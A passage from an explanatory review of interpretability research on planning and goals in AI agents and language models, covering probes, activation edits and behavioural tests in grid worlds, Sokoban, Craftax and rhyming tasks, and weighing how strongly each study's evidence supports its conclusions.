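Next, they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. About half of all wrong moves would lead towards any given object by chance, so the model evidently had a bias towards the key, but not an overwhelming one.

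In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. To tell how much of this was due to the key, we'd also need to know how often the model took that route when there was no key.

The model may have treated collecting keys as a goal, believed there was a door somewhere, or followed a habit learned from text about games. Arghal and colleagues suspect the habit, because collecting keys usually leads to progress in games. Telling the model that the grid has no door would test whether it believed there was one. If it then ignored the key, it had probably expected a door.

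To see how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network classified up to 76% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on the same grids. Even on the largest grids, the decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but they missed many walls.

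The decoded maps can help distinguish an agent that has a goal but an inaccurate map from one that has no goal. If the goal is above the agent but the map shows it to the left, moving left is a mistake that would be correct if the map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues found that 58% of the agent's mistakes were of this kind, and they conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

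That conclusion may be too strong. The model made the right move 87% of the time judged on the real grid, but 82.5% judged on the decoded map, so the map contains errors that the model didn't make. Some mistakes will also fit a wrong map by luck. This is more likely in open grids, where two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, than in mazes, where usually only one does. In fairly open grids, 88% of mistakes fitted the decoded map, compared with 37% in mazes.

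When Arghal and colleagues let each map include several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But every added position can make more moves count as right, so this is weak evidence that the model plans with an uncertain map.

### Before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. They compared activations from just before the model began to reason with activations from just after it finished:

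| What the probes read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the grid | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, more often than after reasoning. Guessing each move at random would succeed only 0.1% of the time. But routes often run straight for several squares, so guessing five moves in the same direction would also succeed much more often than that. This result is much weaker evidence of a long plan than the 50 steps in Sokoban.

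Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from the layout and the longer route towards the next move. The model may also no longer need to hold the route in its activations, because it can reread what it has written.

They then tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only if they edited every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model wrote its move. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The map there could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may keep copies elsewhere.

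### Short horizons in long chains of thought

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read activations throughout models' reasoning on twelve kinds of task and found little sign of a long plan. From outside, a reasoning model can look as if it is carrying out such a plan, because it can write thousands of tokens before it answers a question correctly.

In one task, a model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model with enough foresight could know the answer before it starts to count. But probes of a model trained on this task predicted the answer no better than chance until the end, with accuracy rising from 51% after the second-to-last digit to 97% after the last. For common-sense questions, the probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions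 were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, which suggests that the model had formed a first impression rather than a finished solution.

Probes for the reasoning itself also predicted only a short way ahead. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's five best guesses included the correct one more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks with very regular reasoning.

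In the counting task, Xu and colleagues could predict the total length of the model's reasoning from its start. This could be possible without the model having planned every step, because a longer sequence takes longer to count and the whole sequence is in the model's input. The prediction failed when the length of the reasoning depended on a path that the model still had to find.

These results conflict with earlier studies that predicted upcoming steps or final answers from early activations and took this as a sign of a global plan. Xu and colleagues argue that such early predictions succeed on easy questions or through shortcuts such as input length.

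The evidence supports their conclusion better for results than for methods. A person who starts counting the digits knows what to do but not the answer. Similarly, a model could represent "go through the sequence and keep count" from the beginning, and a probe for the final answer would not detect it. Such a plan could explain the long, orderly reasoning that we see from outside.

On the counting task, the outside evidence agrees with the probe results, since models that had to answer without reasoning did little better than chance. On other tasks, models can compute further ahead without writing. In the branching puzzles, some traced seven connections before answering. A model that can write may have less need to compute that far ahead.

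Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer another explanation for short planning horizons. They suggest that a model's plan shifts as its own text accumulates, so its early activations are a poor guide to what it will write later. They asked two small models to list 60 random adult heights, then used the activations to predict the height three places ahead. The predictions were much better later in the list, where they explained about 80% of the variation in one model's heights and almost all of it in the other's.

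The models may have settled into a plan, as Yan and colleagues argue. But the models always wrote the most likely next token, which can produce repetitive lists that are predictable without any plan. Each regression also used only 69 lists, with more than 3,500 activation values per list, so it could fit them closely by chance. The result needs testing on new lists.

### Looking for a goal inside an agent

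Goals are harder to find than plans, because a plan implies particular actions that researchers can check, while a goal may not correspond to anything separate in the network. In one attempt, researchers studied an agent with about five million parameters trained on the survival game Craftax. They trained probes on its activations to identify which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's observations were about as accurate, because the surroundings and inventory usually make the next useful task obvious. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

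The researchers then retrained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. They concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no general planner that they could redirect. But training on a new reward can create a preference that the agent never had, so a successful transplant is weak evidence about its original goals.

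In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent's goals through its behaviour, as a biologist might. They built ForageWorld, a foraging game based on Craftax, in which the agent sees only a small part of a large map and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent has a memory but no separate model of the world. In each new map, it first walked in loops that began and ended near its starting point, as some insects do, and later moved more directly between places where it had found food.

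Researchers fitted a statistical model to the agent's returns to food patches to find out what it was looking for. The agent tended to return to patches it had visited recently and where it had seen many cows and few predators. The model describes which features go together with a return, but doesn't show that they cause it. It also places the choice 50 steps before the agent eats, so an agent that came across the food by accident would count as having chosen it. An experimenter could remove a patch while the agent is too far away to notice. If the agent still heads there, it is relying on memory rather than on what it sees.

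Simmons-Edler and colleagues also predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state, and did so better than a simple estimate based on its average speed. They take this as a sign of planning. However, they had also trained the agent to report its current position. In agents without this extra training, the prediction was no better than chance, although these agents performed about as well in small maps. Knowing where an agent is and which way it tends to move may be enough to predict roughly where it will be, even if it has no plan. A better test would be to edit the internal state to represent a different destination and watch where the agent goes.

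### Mechanisms that behave alike

In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that it is very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning implicitly. An agent walking towards food may be following a planned route, deciding afresh at each step or using a simple rule.

Any experiment records an agent's choices in a limited number of situations, so it can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same choices in those situations. The Sokoban network's gain from a pause, for example, could have come from repairing a single plan or from competition between several routes. More tests can rule out particular alternatives. The inner part of a Sokoban board has 64 squares, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to place walls on it. A network with 1.3 million parameters can't store a separate answer for each, so its success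 on thousands of new levels rules out memorising, but not a compact set of rules like the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues built to imitate planners.

No behavioural test can separate two mechanisms that respond alike in every possible situation, but the difference still matters to someone who wants to change the agent. For example, strengthening the route-extending connections helped the Sokoban network on a large board, but nobody could have known from its moves alone to try this.

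When an agent fails under unfamiliar conditions, examining its activations can sometimes help explain why, for instance if they contain a correct plan that the agent then fails to carry out. But a probe trained under ordinary conditions may also stop working under unfamiliar ones, so the agent may still have a plan even if the probe doesn't detect it.

### Information that a network doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give an example of a successful probe that reveals little about how a model works. They asked language models to complete rhyming couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "fright" and whose second might end in "night". In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could often predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model began the second line.

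They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a line that ended in a different word, such as "fear". In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line rhyme with the new word in up to 63% of attempts. In the other thirteen models, it almost never did, even though information about the rhyme was readable at the line break. Those models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and in the larger ones, editing the activations at that word usually changed the rhyme.

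A probe can also mix information that the network uses with information that merely accompanies it, as happened in Sokoban. By the lenient measure, editing with probes changed the player's own moves 21% of the time, compared with 53% when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the route channels directly.

A large edit can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal play, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make the player move at random. An edit that works may show only that the network can respond to a signal from outside. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally relies on the information at the line break or responds to it only when somebody inserts it. Comparing edits with random ones of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did, helps rule out the possibility that any edit of that size would have the same effect. Deleting the information and checking whether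 the behaviour suffers can test whether the network normally needs it.

All these methods require access to the agent's activations, and usually to its weights, so outside researchers can't apply them to models such as o3. The following table compares what each method can contribute when it is available:

| Question | Disturbing the interface | Reading activations with probes | Editing activations or connections |
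|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent plan? | Shows whether later consequences affect its present choice, though learned rules may produce the same response | Shows whether its future actions are readable in advance, though it may not use this information | Shows whether changing the plan changes what it does |
| How far ahead? | Shows how distant a consequence can be and still affect the choice, but discounting and search depth can look alike | Shows how many future actions are readable, though a weak probe misses some and regular behaviour is predictable without a plan | Shows whether editing a distant part of the plan changes behaviour when the agent gets there |
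| Toward what? | Shows which outcomes its choices follow across changed environments, though several rewards may still fit | Shows whether it represents a possible target, but not whether it wants it | Shows whether it pursues a different target after the edit, though the edit may have created that preference |
| By what algorithm? | Rules out algorithms that predict a different response to some test | Shows intermediate steps, such as a route growing from both ends | Shows which parts the choice depends on, and in small networks can uncover much of the algorithm |
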